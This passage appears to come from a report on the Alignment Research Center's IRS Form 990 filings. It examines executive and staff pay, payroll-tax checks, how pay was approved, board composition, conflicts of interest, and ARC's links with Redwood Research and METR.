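The pay figures are totals for the calendar year, not annual salaries, so a low figure may mean that someone worked for only part of the year.

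Xu's pay in 2022 was 54% of ARC's wages that year and $140,941 more than he earned in 2023. Intellispect's extract from the 2022 return has no explanation for the high figure. The full return should include Schedule J, which splits the pay of listed people who received more than $150,000 into salary, bonus and other payments.

ARC's payroll taxes suggest that the figure is not a typing error. In 2022 US employers paid 6.2% Social Security tax on the first $147,000 of each employee's wages and 1.45% Medicare tax on all wages. ARC paid $671,392 in wages, so its tax would have been roughly:

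- **If nobody earned more than $147,000:** $51,361
- **If Xu earned $365,792 and everyone else earned less than $147,000:** $37,796

ARC reported $39,967 of payroll taxes, $2,171 more than the lower amount, and state payroll taxes could explain the difference. Xu therefore probably did receive about $365,000 in wages, but the reason is still unknown.

### Hilton's pay and his promotion

ARC wrote in its 2024 return that its executive director's pay "did not increase upon promotion from individual researcher". This must refer to Hilton, whose reportable pay nevertheless rose by $29,632 (9.9%) between 2023 and 2024.

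Both can be true, because the note is about his rate of pay when he changed jobs, while the form gives his total pay for each calendar year. ARC could have raised his salary before the promotion, or given all its staff a raise later. A bonus would also have increased the total.

Hilton may also have worked for only part of 2023. His 2023 pay equals almost 11 months at his 2024 rate. The 2022 return does not list him, so he earned no more than $100,000 from ARC that year. The theory team hired two people in 2023, and if he was one of them and started around the beginning of February, his salary could have been the same in both years.

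### Evaluations staff in early 2024

ARC's 2024 return does not show what it paid Barnes and several of her colleagues before they moved to METR. METR's return lists that pay in its column for pay from related organisations. Scott's entry there matches his ARC pay to the dollar, so the other entries are almost certainly ARC pay too.

| Person | Role at METR | Pay from ARC | Pay from METR | Total for 2024 |
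|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao Lin | Technical staff | $84,127 | $184,335 | $268,462 |
| Chris Painter | Policy staff | $84,123 | $167,556 | $251,679 |
| Elizabeth Barnes | CTO, CEO | $75,637 | $172,737 | $248,374 |
| Emma Abele | CEO, COO | $52,375 | $190,395 | $242,770 |
| Hjalmar Wijk | Technical staff | $67,212 | $160,170 | $227,382 |

ARC paid these five people $363,474 in 2024. Barnes's total from the two charities was 11% more than ARC had paid her in 2023, and Wijk's was 17% more.

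ARC may have left them out because each received less than $100,000 from ARC itself. But pay from related organisations also counts towards the thresholds, and ARC treated METR as a related organisation when it reported Scott's pay. If Barnes was still a key employee in early 2024, ARC should probably have listed her.

### How ARC set pay

On Form 990, filers report whether independent people approved pay using data on comparable jobs and recorded the decision. They answer separately for the top official and for other officers and key employees.

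Form 990 has a two-part question on whether independent people reviewed and approved pay, using data on comparable jobs and recording their decision. The first part covers the top executive, and the second covers other officers and key employees. ARC answered no to both parts in 2021, when it had no paid officers, and yes to both in 2023. In 2023, a committee of board members with no personal interest in the decision set pay for top managers and highly paid staff, using studies by outside lawyers. The board had only two voting members at the end of that year.

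By the time of the 2024 return, ARC had put all staff on salary bands. The bands followed the recommendations of an independent survey of similar organisations, and the independent board members approved them. The form asks whether independent people reviewed and approved pay, using data on comparable salaries and recording how they decided. ARC answered no for its top official, Hilton, and yes for its other officers and key employees. Perhaps the board did not review Hilton's pay separately because he kept his researcher's salary, but the return does not explain the answer.

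### The board

ARC's board was small throughout. The returns list these directors:

| Director | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | President | President | Chair | Member |
| Daniel Dewey | Member | Member | Member | Member |
| Holden Karnofsky | Secretary and treasurer | Secretary and treasurer | Left in April | |
| Jacob Hilton | | | | President |
| Buck Shlegeris | | | | Member |
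| Benjamin Hoskin | | | | Member |

Hilton was the only director ARC paid. Five people served on the board during 2024, but it ended the year with three voting members, two of them independent. The three were probably Shlegeris, Hoskin and Hilton, who could not count as independent because ARC employed him. If so, Christiano and Dewey left during the year. By September 2026 the board consisted of Christiano, Shlegeris and Hoskin.

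Karnofsky had a conflict of interest because he was an officer of ARC while he helped lead Open Philanthropy, which recommended both of its known grants to ARC in 2022. He worked about an hour a week for ARC, without pay. The 2023 return records his departure but not the reason.

Neither Open Philanthropy's list of grants nor its short description of the November grant mentions that Karnofsky was on ARC's board. ARC's returns don't record whether he took part in any decision about the grants, and Form 990 has no question about this. ARC counted all three of its directors, including Karnofsky, as independent in 2021. The IRS test for independence mainly concerns pay from the charity and business dealings with it, so a director can work for a major funder and still pass.

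ARC had a written conflict of interest policy in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Directors, officers and key employees had to disclose possible conflicts every year, and the board reviewed the disclosures at its annual meeting. The disclosures are not public. If the policy still applies, Christiano would presumably have to disclose his seat on OpenAI's board. ARC reported no policy on keeping and destroying documents in any of those three years.

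### Ties to Redwood Research and METR

In its 2021 return, ARC listed Redwood Research, another nonprofit that works on AI alignment, as a related organisation. The two shared paid employees and facilities, according to Siviq's copy of the return. ARC reported no grants, loans or reimbursements between them.

The return does not name the shared employees or explain why the two organisations were related. Neither controlled the other, so the most likely reason is that the same people held a majority on both boards. Sharing staff and space may have helped keep ARC's costs down in its first year, when it spent only $6,289 on premises.

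ARC reported no related organisations in 2023, so its formal link with Redwood had ended by then. ARC regained a personal connection to Redwood in 2024, when Redwood co-founder Shlegeris joined ARC's board. He was unpaid and spent about 15 minutes a week on the role.

ARC again reported a related organisation in 2024, evidently METR. Scott was treasurer of both charities for at least part of that year. METR's return also lists its chief operating officer, Rajiv Dattani, as treasurer, so one probably replaced the other at METR during the year. Scott was still ARC's treasurer in September 2026.
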